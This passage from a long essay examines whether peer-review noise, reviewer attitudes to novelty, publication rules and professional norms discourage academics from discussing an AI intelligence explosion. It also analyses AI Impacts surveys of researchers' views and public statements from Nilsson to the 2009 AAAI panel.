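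Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. After correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, they divided each score into a part that a paper's reviewers shared and a part peculiar to one reviewer, and found that the two parts were about equal. Reviewers in 2014 also had to say whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the main score, so an unusual paper's chances may depend even more on who reviews it.

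The problem is probably not limited to one conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in ICLR's reviews from 2017 to 2025, and its simulation of two separate committees produced the same level of disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021.

Randomness in peer review affects safe and unusual topics alike, so it gives a student little reason to avoid an unusual topic unless that topic also lowers the chance of acceptance. Suppose a safe paper has a 25 per cent chance at each conference, an unusual one has 15 per cent, and the student can submit each paper three times. If the decisions are independent, the safe paper has a 58 per cent chance of being accepted somewhere and the unusual paper 39 per cent. A student who writes five papers and needs three acceptances would succeed 64 per cent of the time with safe topics, but only 29 per cent of the time with unusual ones. The 15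 per cent is invented, but the example shows how a slightly lower chance of acceptance at each conference could become a serious disadvantage over a doctorate.

Randomness also makes such a penalty hard to detect from experience. With the same numbers, a rejection is 85 per cent likely if the topic carries a penalty and 75 per cent likely if it doesn't, so one rejection is almost no evidence of a penalty. Even five rejections in a row would not quite double the odds that it exists. Authors may read more into a rejection, because they tend to expect acceptance. In a 2021 survey by Beygelzimer and colleagues, the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70 per cent, nearly three times the real rate. Someone that confident will look for a reason for the rejection, and can easily blame an unusual topic.

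Cortes and Lawrence see an advantage in inconsistency, because if reviewers are going to make mistakes, making different ones means that no type of paper is shut out completely. Rejected authors can also submit elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to publication in other conferences or journals.

### Whether reviewers punish novelty

Studies of whether science penalises unusual work seem to conflict. The main ones measure novelty by counting unusual combinations of existing knowledge, such as keywords or cited journals that rarely appear together.

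Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers penalized highly novel proposals in a grant competition that the team helped to run at an American medical school. In the competition, 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease, without knowing who had written them. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points or so lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the more ordinary proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

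Boudreau and colleagues accept that the most novel proposals might have been worse on average, since they could not randomise novelty. They did assign reviewers to proposals at random, and reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own research about one point lower than the most distant ones, probably because experts notice more faults. Machine-learning reviewers are experts on AI research, so the same tendency would make them hard on papers about automating it, but also on ordinary machine-learning papers.

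*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) tracked 14 years of citations to articles published in 2001, starting from a set of 773,311. It compared the most novel 1 per cent in each field with articles that cited no new combination of journals. The highly novel articles had about 40 per cent higher odds of ending up among the 1 per cent most cited, but they were also more likely to get hardly any citations. In the first two years, they were less likely to be among the most cited.

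This delay could hurt a postdoc on a short contract. One who publishes a novel paper and applies for professorships two years later may look less successful than a colleague who chose a safer subject, even if the novel paper turns out to matter more. Novel papers also take longer to get through journals, according to Information Matters' *Higher Novelty Longer Handling Process* (2022), which summarises a study of about 700,000 publications.

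Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel articles appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of recent citations per article, was about 18 per cent lower than expected. They take this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work. But they had data only on published articles, so they could not rule out that some authors never submitted their work to leading journals.

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied accepted manuscripts and many rejected ones from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The journals accepted 32 per cent of manuscripts on average, and the rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers were close to neutral about novelty, while editors favoured it even among papers that reviewers liked equally. The data are missing about half of the manuscripts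 rejected by the biology journal *Cell*.

Convention helped even more than novelty. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional fifth. Manuscripts that scored high on both measures generally did best. This is possible because novelty depends on a manuscript's most unusual combinations of cited journals, and conventionality on its typical ones. Manuscripts that cited a very wide range of journals did worse, which might count against a paper that applies growth economics to AI research.

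Grant reviewers and journal reviewers may treat surprising ideas differently without either group being biased. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which a surprising idea is one that reviewers initially consider unlikely. Finished papers contain results that can change reviewers' minds, which grant proposals don't yet have. The same fair-minded reviewers could therefore reject surprising proposals and welcome surprising papers.

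Even a careful argument that AI progress will explode is more like a proposal than a finished paper, because the decisive result is still in the future. Reviewers' doubts would then be reasonable, and the author could best respond by measuring something, such as how much AI already speeds up research or how quickly returns diminish.

An intelligence explosion may also not count as a novel idea, since Good published it in the 1960s. A reviewer could reject a paper about it because the idea is both old and unproven. The studies of novelty would not detect this reaction, because they measure how unusual a paper's references are rather than how bold its claims are.

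### Whether critics seem more intelligent

The best-known evidence that criticizing others' work makes people look smarter is *Brilliant but Cruel*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. She ran two studies in which people read excerpts from real book reviews, along with versions edited to be more positive or more negative without changing the content. Readers thought the negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the positive review's content higher, according to the abstract reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*. They also liked the negative reviewers less. The Dish (2014) describes a version in which 55 students read two *New York Times* reviews by the same critic and thought whoever wrote the negative one was much smarter.

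The result fits the professor's remark, but students judging a stranger's book review are in a very different situation from a conference committee. An anonymous reviewer can impress only the area chair and perhaps the other reviewers. The result applies better to seminars and hiring meetings, where colleagues can see who is criticizing. Amabile also measured how critics look to other people, not whether people become more critical in order to look clever.

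Online shoppers seem to react in the opposite way. In *Are Critics More Credible?*, Kim and Goodman (2023) found that people who write negative product reviews seem less credible than people who write positive ones. They attribute this to shoppers expecting positive reviews, which makes a critic depart from the norm. The study didn't repeat Amabile's experiment, but it suggests that the effect depends on the audience. Although neither experiment tested this, a critic might seem competent in a department where everyone expects criticism but out of touch at an AI company where everyone expects rapid progress.

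Criticism may also influence group decisions more than praise does. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* cites research showing that people usually give negative information more weight than equally strong positive information. It argues that this leads scientists reviewing in groups to focus on a proposal's weaknesses, partly because people associate criticism with expertise. A speculative paper with one obvious weakness could suffer more from such a discussion than a modest paper with no serious flaws.

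### What the neural-network story can prove

AI researchers have their own famous example of experts dismissing an idea that later worked. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, simple neural networks that learned to classify patterns. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that the simplest of these networks could not perform certain basic tasks. In the usual telling, the book stopped most neural-network research for more than a decade.

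The sociologist Mikel Olazaran found this too simple in his 1996 study of the controversy. Researchers could interpret the proofs in different ways, and the proofs did not settle what networks with more layers could do. Olazaran argued that the official view came to be that neural networks were a dead end because symbolic AI, the rival approach that represented knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, was gaining money and authority. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history of the debate.

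Neural networks fell out of fashion again in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton has recalled in lectures that NeurIPS turned down one of his deep-learning papers in 2007 because it had already accepted one on the subject. He also says a reviewer told Yoshua Bengio around 2009 that papers about neural networks had no place at ICML. Within a few years, deep learning dominated both conferences.

These stories come from researchers who turned out to be right, which is why people retell them. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that case studies of peer review tend to focus on its failures. Suppose reviewers reject 1,000 papers on unfashionable ideas and ten of the ideas turn out to be right. People will retell the stories of those ten rejections, and hardly anyone will remember the other 990. We therefore can't tell from such stories whether reviewers are usually right or usually wrong.

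Studies that follow rejected papers in general are more informative. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) tracked manuscripts at three leading medical journals and found that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions, although they rejected some papers that later became highly cited. At NeurIPS in 2014, review scores correlated weakly with later citations among rejected papers (0.22) and did not predict citations among accepted ones. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

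AI researchers undervalued neural networks for years, so the field can be slow to recognize a correct idea. But reviewers' dislike of an idea is not evidence that it is correct. Supporters of neural networks could win the argument by beating other methods on public tests, as they did in image recognition in 2012. People who predict an intelligence explosion have no comparable test yet.

### Where an argument about future AI can appear

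Conferences have recently added tracks for papers that argue instead of reporting results. ICML had one for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS started its own in 2025. NeurIPS described these as papers that argue for a view about what should be done, and said it would judge them by different criteria from research papers.

The new position paper track was harder to get into than the main track. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, reported 657 submissions. According to NeurIPS, 496 remained after withdrawals and early rejections, and the conference accepted 40 of these, or about 8 per cent. The main track accepted 24.5 per cent of 21,575 papers, according to the forum user root (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*. The position paper track's low rate was partly due to a decision about how to run a pilot, so it does not show that reviewers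 disliked speculation.

NeurIPS (2026) planned to bring the track's acceptance rate closer to those of its other tracks. It also acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical topics in 2025. Such a bias might have hurt a mathematical paper on whether returns to AI research diminish, and without new results the paper would also have been hard to get into the main track.

Interest in the NeurIPS position paper track grew, but AI had written some of the papers. In 2026 the conference decided to reject 178 submissions without review for breaking its rules on using AI. These were 18.4 per cent of the track's submissions, which implies a total of about 970. The organisers also asked for evidence that people had done a substantial part of the work on another 123 papers.

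AI-written papers have also made it harder to share some papers before peer review. Computer scientists often post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before reviewers have accepted them. At the end of October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The archive said that AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write, and it presented the change mainly as stricter enforcement of existing rules, according to 404 Media. The Decoder reports that the change does not affect ordinary research papers.

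The rule had nothing to do with the intelligence explosion, but it affects the subject because so much of the discussion is argument. An academic whose paper contains only an argument now needs reviewers' approval before posting it in the section where other computer scientists look for new work. The academic can still post it on a blog or an internet forum, but other academics are less likely to take it seriously there. Adding a model or an experiment could keep the rule from applying, and would also make reviewers more likely to approve the paper.

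Workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside main conferences, are usually easier to get into. ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement gave researchers a respectable place to present work on the subject, although hiring committees generally give workshop papers less weight than main-conference papers. Philosophy journals will consider a careful argument about something that has not happened. Chalmers published *The Singularity* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, for example, but he was already an eminent philosopher, and a machine-learning student would probably get much less credit for a similar article.

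### How to test reviewers' reaction to the subject

None of the experiments described here changed a paper's subject while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show whether reviewers rate a paper lower for mentioning an intelligence explosion. Researchers could test this with real technical papers, for example on AI agents that improve their own training code. One version of each paper would present the work as a step towards recursive self-improvement, and the other as a way to save engineers' time. Each reviewer recruited for the experiment would see only one version. The researchers would need about 250 independent decisions on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 25 to 15 per cent.

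A third version could present the same results as evidence that self-improvement soon stops. If reviewers marked down both versions that mentioned self-improvement, they would probably be objecting to speculation in general. If they marked down only the version that predicted continued self-improvement, they would be objecting to that conclusion.

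## What researchers answer in anonymous surveys

If fear keeps academics quiet about an intelligence explosion, they should be more open to the idea when their answers can't be traced to them. Anonymous surveys are the closest available test of this, because a doctoral student risks almost nothing by ticking "likely" on a web form. They also reach many more people than the 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed, including some who would never discuss the subject in a recorded interview.

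Surveys show only what researchers say in private, however, so their answers still have to be compared with public statements.

### A poll from 1972

Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory Lighthill was about to criticise, published the results of the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, the earliest known survey about human-level AI. He wrote very little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. (AI Impacts is a research organisation in Berkeley that studies forecasts about AI.)

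Researchers polled in 1972 were more cautious than the field's reputation suggests, and the public heard too little of their doubt. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites a claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Yet only about a quarter of those polled in 1972 expected a machine of human-level intelligence within 20 years. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the forecasts were too distant to have been refuted by then. The 50-year forecasts have since failed.

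The poll also included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In the same year McCarthy, Michie and eight other researchers met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of their work. They predicted various risks but said it was too early to do anything about them. Powell (2023) argues that this was a disingenuous excuse, made partly because of threats to funding. That is a historian's judgement of other people's motives, but it suggests that concern about grants was already influencing how AI researchers discussed the future.

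### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The modern series of surveys began in the spring of 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. Of these, 352 replied (21 per cent), and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences and received 738 replies (17 per cent). The October 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 researchers replied (15 per cent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

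All three surveys presented an argument that "some people" have made: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents then estimated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

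| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The most recent figures come from 299 of the 2,778 respondents because each person saw only some of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the journal article, gives these totals.

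In 2023, 53 per cent of researchers gave the argument at least an even chance. Writers often report this figure, and it matches the sum of the full percentages in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The journal article gives only the median answer and a chart that mistakenly pairs "quite likely" with 0–20 per cent. The equivalent figures for earlier surveys were 51 per cent in 2016 and 54 per cent in 2022. With samples this size, each figure could be off by about six percentage points through chance alone, so there is no sign of a trend.

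The 53 per cent figure overstates the argument's popularity. The middle option runs from 41 to 60 per cent, so it includes people who thought the argument slightly more likely to be wrong than right. In 2023, only 29 per cent chose one of the two higher options, while 47 per cent chose one of the two lower ones. Three of the five options, which were almost equal in width, also count as "at least an even chance", so random answers would have produced a result of about 60 per cent.

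Still, about three quarters of respondents gave the argument more than a 20 per cent chance of being right, so a student who assumes that everyone at a conference would dismiss it is probably wrong about most of the people there. A researcher can, however, give an idea a 30 per cent chance and still think poorly of colleagues who talk about it constantly.

### What "broadly correct" leaves open

Someone could tick "likely" in this survey and still truthfully tell a journalist that they don't expect an intelligence explosion soon. The argument starts from AI doing nearly all research and development, and respondents did not have to believe that this would happen in their lifetimes. They also had to accept only that the feedback loop "could" speed up progress tenfold, not that it would.

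In another respect, the question is stricter than most definitions of an intelligence explosion, because it covers technology in general, including drugs, aircraft and power stations. A researcher who expects AI systems to improve explosively, but clinical trials and construction to continue at roughly their old speed, would have to answer "unlikely".

AI Impacts asked other respondents two related questions. Both assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the organisers call high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically within two years, for example by a factor of ten, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions was 10 per cent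 within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. The first three medians were the same in 2016, and the fourth was 50 per cent.

Grace and colleagues described explosive progress as "possible but improbable", based on the two-year answers from 2016. But the medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. At least a quarter put the chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years at 50 per cent or more, and at least a quarter put it at 5 per cent or less.

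The medians of about one half for the argument and 20 per cent for a rapid speed-up are compatible. Different people answered the two questions, the first question allows five years and the second only two, and "could" is weaker than "will". Someone could cite the same survey to present researchers as either believers or sceptics.

The condition that AI does the research matters even more. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A researcher who held these views and thought the explosion argument had a 50 per cent chance of being right would put the chance that the process had at least begun at about 5 per cent by 2027 and 25 per cent by 2047. Such a researcher could sincerely sound dismissive about an explosion in the 2020s.

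### Who replied, and how private the answers were

More than four in five of the researchers invited in 2023 did not reply, so the results depend on whether those who did were typical. Of those who replied, 53 per cent gave the argument at least an even chance. The true share would be 36 per cent if researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and 69 per cent if they were half as likely.

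Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the Harvard audience at a debate a question from the 2023 survey, about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median AI researcher had said 5 per cent, while the median audience member, answering before the debate, chose the range from 40 to 60 per cent. The paper says the main reasons for the difference probably include the audience having chosen to attend, along with small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress.

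Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling researchers only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and by paying them $50. An earlier survey, held in 2012 and 2013, was much more open about its purpose. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in AI. It promised anonymity and urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", but it also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which could easily have put sceptics off replying.

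The organisers of the later surveys also used public information to compare people who replied with people who did not. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person invited. The share of company researchers among those who replied was only 61 per cent of their share among those who didn't. If company researchers are more likely to expect an explosion, having too few of them would have lowered the 53 per cent slightly. Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts, since only 8 per cent had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. These checks cannot rule out that people who replied held different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't.

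One strength of the sample is its many early-career researchers, who have the most to lose from voicing an unpopular opinion. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less.

These surveys are anonymous only in a limited sense. In 2022 AI Impacts promised to keep names out of the published results and data, but also told respondents that Katja Grace, who led the survey, would control their data. Researchers received personal links by email, so a very nervous one might have softened an answer. Others evidently didn't mind people knowing they had taken part, because the AI Impacts page on the 2022 survey thanks many participants by name, without revealing their answers.

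Survey organisers could fairly easily test whether anonymity changes the answers. In a 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another, and the first group replied substantially more often. AI Impacts could divide researchers in the same way and tell one group that their names would appear beside their answers. About 390 answers from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 53 to 43 per cent. Many people in the named group might refuse to answer, which would also be informative.

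### How the dates for human-level AI moved

Researchers' dates for human-level AI have changed much more than their views on an explosion. AI Impacts used two definitions, one about all tasks and one about all occupations:

| Survey | 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance of the same | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
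|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the 50 per cent date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. In the previous six years, it had moved by only one. The later survey covered more conferences, but that doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two gave almost the same dates as the others. Yet support for the explosion argument did not change. Researchers seem to have treated ChatGPT as evidence about when capable machines will arrive, but not about whether progress will then compound.

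The forecast dates are very sensitive to wording. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so asking about all tasks and asking about all occupations should give similar dates, but the answers are about 70 years apart. The format of the question also had a large effect. Respondents who named the year by which they expected a 50 per cent chance of success on all tasks gave a combined forecast of 17 years away. For those who instead gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years, it was 34 years away. AI Impacts did not vary the main explosion question in this way, so nobody knows how much different wording would have changed the 53 per cent figure.

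The answers most relevant to an intelligence explosion, those about AI research, were especially confused. In 2023, respondents expected machines to take over AI researchers' jobs later than surgeons' jobs, and later than they expected machines to be able to do every task. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often suggested computing and mathematical jobs. They also skipped one version of the question about automating AI researchers more often than any other question, although 90 per cent of those who saw it answered.

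Researchers may have judged their own work to be unusually hard because they know its difficulties best, or because people like to think they are irreplaceable. Either reason would make automated AI research seem distant even without pressure from colleagues. They gave much earlier dates for parts of the job, expecting AI to be able to replicate a good machine-learning paper in about 12 years and to research and write one in about 19.

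Not all of the more recent forecasts give earlier dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens in the 21st century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the institute chose its panel instead of inviting all the authors at a conference, and its milestone differs from both of AI Impacts' definitions. But distant dates were still common among experts who had seen the AI systems of early 2026.

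### Why other surveys seem to disagree

People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely often cite two other surveys from 2025. In a survey for an AAAI panel's report on the future of AI research, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only about 3 per cent named existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end humans' control over their future, as their main worry.

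The AAAI result concerns one method of reaching AGI, which is building larger versions of today's models. A researcher could think this method will never work, expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2045, and believe that progress would then explode. Many of the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed likewise expected automated AI research to need a conceptual breakthrough. The result is a good reason to expect any explosion to come later, but it is little evidence of whether researchers believe that AI progress would compound.

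The University College London result depends on asking people for their main worry. If each of 100 researchers saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity and a 90 per cent chance that it would flood the internet with lies, all 100 might name the lies. A newspaper could then accurately report that no researcher was mainly worried about extinction, even though every one of them saw a 5 per cent chance of it.

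In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. When respondents rated eleven dangers separately, 86 per cent said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and at least 30 per cent said the same of each of the others.

Vaguer questions give different impressions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors in which 72 per cent were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17 per cent were pessimistic. They also cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, in which 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A professor could consistently be optimistic about where AI will end up and still think such a catastrophe is plausible.

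Answers to these questions about danger are also an imperfect guide to views on an intelligence explosion. A researcher may expect AI to improve itself rapidly without causing harm, or may fear a disaster caused by a system that never improves itself.

### Differences between universities and companies

AI Impacts has not reported academics' and company researchers' answers to the explosion question separately, although that comparison matters most here. The published comparisons on other questions show little difference. In 2023 the median academic and the median company researcher both gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. The median company researcher gave a 30 per cent chance of an outcome that was good on balance, compared with 25 per cent for the median academic.

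A modest difference between academic and industry researchers on the explosion question would be hard to detect anyway. In 2016, 82 per cent of respondents worked in academia and 21 per cent in industry, with some in both. If a fifth of the 299 people who answered in 2023 worked in industry, the two groups would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Combining all three years would reduce this to about 8 points. "Industry" also includes banks, carmakers and small start-ups, whereas the usual comparison is between universities and frontier companies.

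Forecasts differed more clearly by where respondents had studied. In 2016, the combined forecast for machines that can do every task was 30 years away among respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years away among those with degrees from North America. The gap had narrowed by 2023, but respondents from Asian universities still expected such machines 11 years sooner than everyone else. This fits poorly with the suggestion from some of Field's interviewees that belief in rapid progress is peculiar to Silicon Valley. However, many of the respondents educated in Asia work elsewhere, and the question was about when such machines would arrive, not about an intelligence explosion.

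Years in the field made no significant difference to the dates respondents gave. Among those with at least 20 years in their field, 48 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Older researchers might be less worried because they remember earlier disappointments, but the gap is small. If students are quieter than professors in public, these answers give little reason to think that very different views are the cause.

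### What researchers think of one another

AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they had ever kept quiet about an intelligence explosion, or why. Its results therefore don't show whether someone who answered "likely" says so in lectures, has never been asked, or hides the opinion from a supervisor.

The survey includes two questions about other people's opinions, which matter because researchers who hide a view usually fear what others will think. In 2023, 671 respondents said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Forty-four per cent said "not much", 46 per cent "a moderate amount" and 10 per cent "a lot". More than half therefore thought their view was somewhat unusual, but they did not say whether they thought their colleagues expected such machines sooner or later than they did. A better question would ask researchers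 to guess how their colleagues had answered, as the 2022 survey of language researchers did on other subjects. If most guessed that only a tenth of the field took the explosion argument seriously, they would have a reason to keep quiet, but it would be based on an underestimate.

The other question is more relevant to the fear of looking foolish. Respondents said how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 11 per cent answered "almost entirely" and 44 per cent "to a large extent", compared with 11 and 48 per cent the year before. They were probably thinking mainly of the public's concerns. But in the 2023 survey, most respondents also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Researchers who share these worries could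 reasonably fear that voicing them at work would make colleagues doubt their technical understanding, even though many of those colleagues are worried too.

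## What academics and professional bodies have said in public, 1995 to 2026

In anonymous surveys, about half of AI researchers give the intelligence explosion argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. Nobody has compared these answers with what the same people say under their own names. But over thirty years, researchers have published essays, committee reports and open letters, mostly by senior people. These show what leading academics were prepared to say in public and which questions they encouraged others to study.

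### The goal that most researchers had dropped

An intelligence explosion was hardly a research question in the 1990s, because few people were trying to build human-level AI. Nils Nilsson thought more researchers should try. He had led Stanford's computer science department and served as president of the AAAI, so he could risk annoying his colleagues. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he described how a field that began by trying to match people's general problem-solving abilities had turned to programs that did one narrow task very well. He predicted that researchers would soon return to the original goal, and that general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Today's AI agents use other software in this way, but the return to the original goal took far longer than Nilsson expected.

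John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, made a similar complaint in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*. He blamed slow progress and the demand for useful products for leading many researchers to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI. He thought that taking these definitions seriously held back students in particular. If so, the definitions would influence what people study even without fear, because students who learn that AI means building better search engines or diagnostic programs don't feel that they are avoiding anything.

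Nilsson did complain that concern for "respectability" had a "stultifying effect on some AI researchers". Bostrom quotes him in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the programmer Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website. Nilsson had heard colleagues say that critics used to mock the field, that it had since made solid progress, and that researchers should not risk their new respectability. Bostrom adds that McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston (who ran MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years) had expressed similar feelings.

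This is unusually direct evidence, because Nilsson was reporting what colleagues told him about their own motives. But these four men had built their careers on symbolic AI, which was losing ground to statistical methods. That gave them some reason to see younger researchers' choices as timid, even though those choices may have been sensible. Machine learning on narrow tasks eventually led to the general systems that Nilsson wanted.

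In 2005 Nilsson returned to the subject in an essay called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He proposed measuring progress by the share of paid jobs that machines could do acceptably, which he called the employment test. Three years later, the slides for his Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), listed the many fields that were using AI's tools and then added, "But Little Work is Being Done Toward HLAI. Why?" (HLAI is human-level AI.)

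Nilsson expected human-level AI this century but was more guarded about what might follow. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) reprinted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and summarised the ideas of Vinge and of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the word "singularity". He called some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish", noted that the whole idea had "provoked much derision", and left readers to make up their own minds. Although he was by then an emeritus professor, he did not say whether he expected an explosion.

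People who still wanted to build general intelligence called their work artificial general intelligence (AGI) to distinguish it from the rest of the field. Ben Goertzel, one of the label's main promoters, chaired an institute that ran AGI conferences. According to Nilsson, he was also director of research at the Singularity Institute. This connection probably hurt AGI's reputation among academics, because anyone who used the label risked seeming to endorse the singularity too.

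The label still reached the mainstream fairly quickly. In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to AGI, and in 2012 the AAAI's own magazine published the resulting paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Adams, Arel and colleagues wrote that AI research had "largely settled for" narrow systems after many valiant attempts at the founders' goal. They proposed milestones based on how children develop.

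### The AAAI's 2009 panel

The AAAI was the first professional body to formally consider an intelligence explosion. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. In describing the panel's task, the AAAI mentioned both Good and Vinge and promised a report on the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. The panel's 25 members included well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. In February 2009, 19 of them met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

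*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) summarised the panel's discussions and reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. A subgroup had examined these ideas mainly as the concerns of lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. It suggested telling people outside the field that these radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

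A student who read this could easily have concluded that the subject was for amateurs. But some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish different kinds. They expected technical work to clarify how likely each kind was and what its risks would be. The panel as a whole also saw value in research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

Horvitz and Selman thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely, but they gave no probability and very little argument. They did mention that AI had made relatively steady progress and that researchers openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. The panel proposed to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion, although some of its members thought nobody had properly defined the term.

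The panellists were probably sincere, since most of them were senior enough to say what they liked. But they were responding to popular interest as well as to the evidence. Horvitz and Selman explained that interest in radical outcomes was growing among non-experts, and mentioned a forthcoming film of Kurzweil's book. Scientists who feel that outsiders are giving their field a bad name have a reason to distance themselves from the idea, whether or not they have studied it closely. The reassurance didn't entirely work, and *The New York Times* reported on the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

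### What happened when a journal asked

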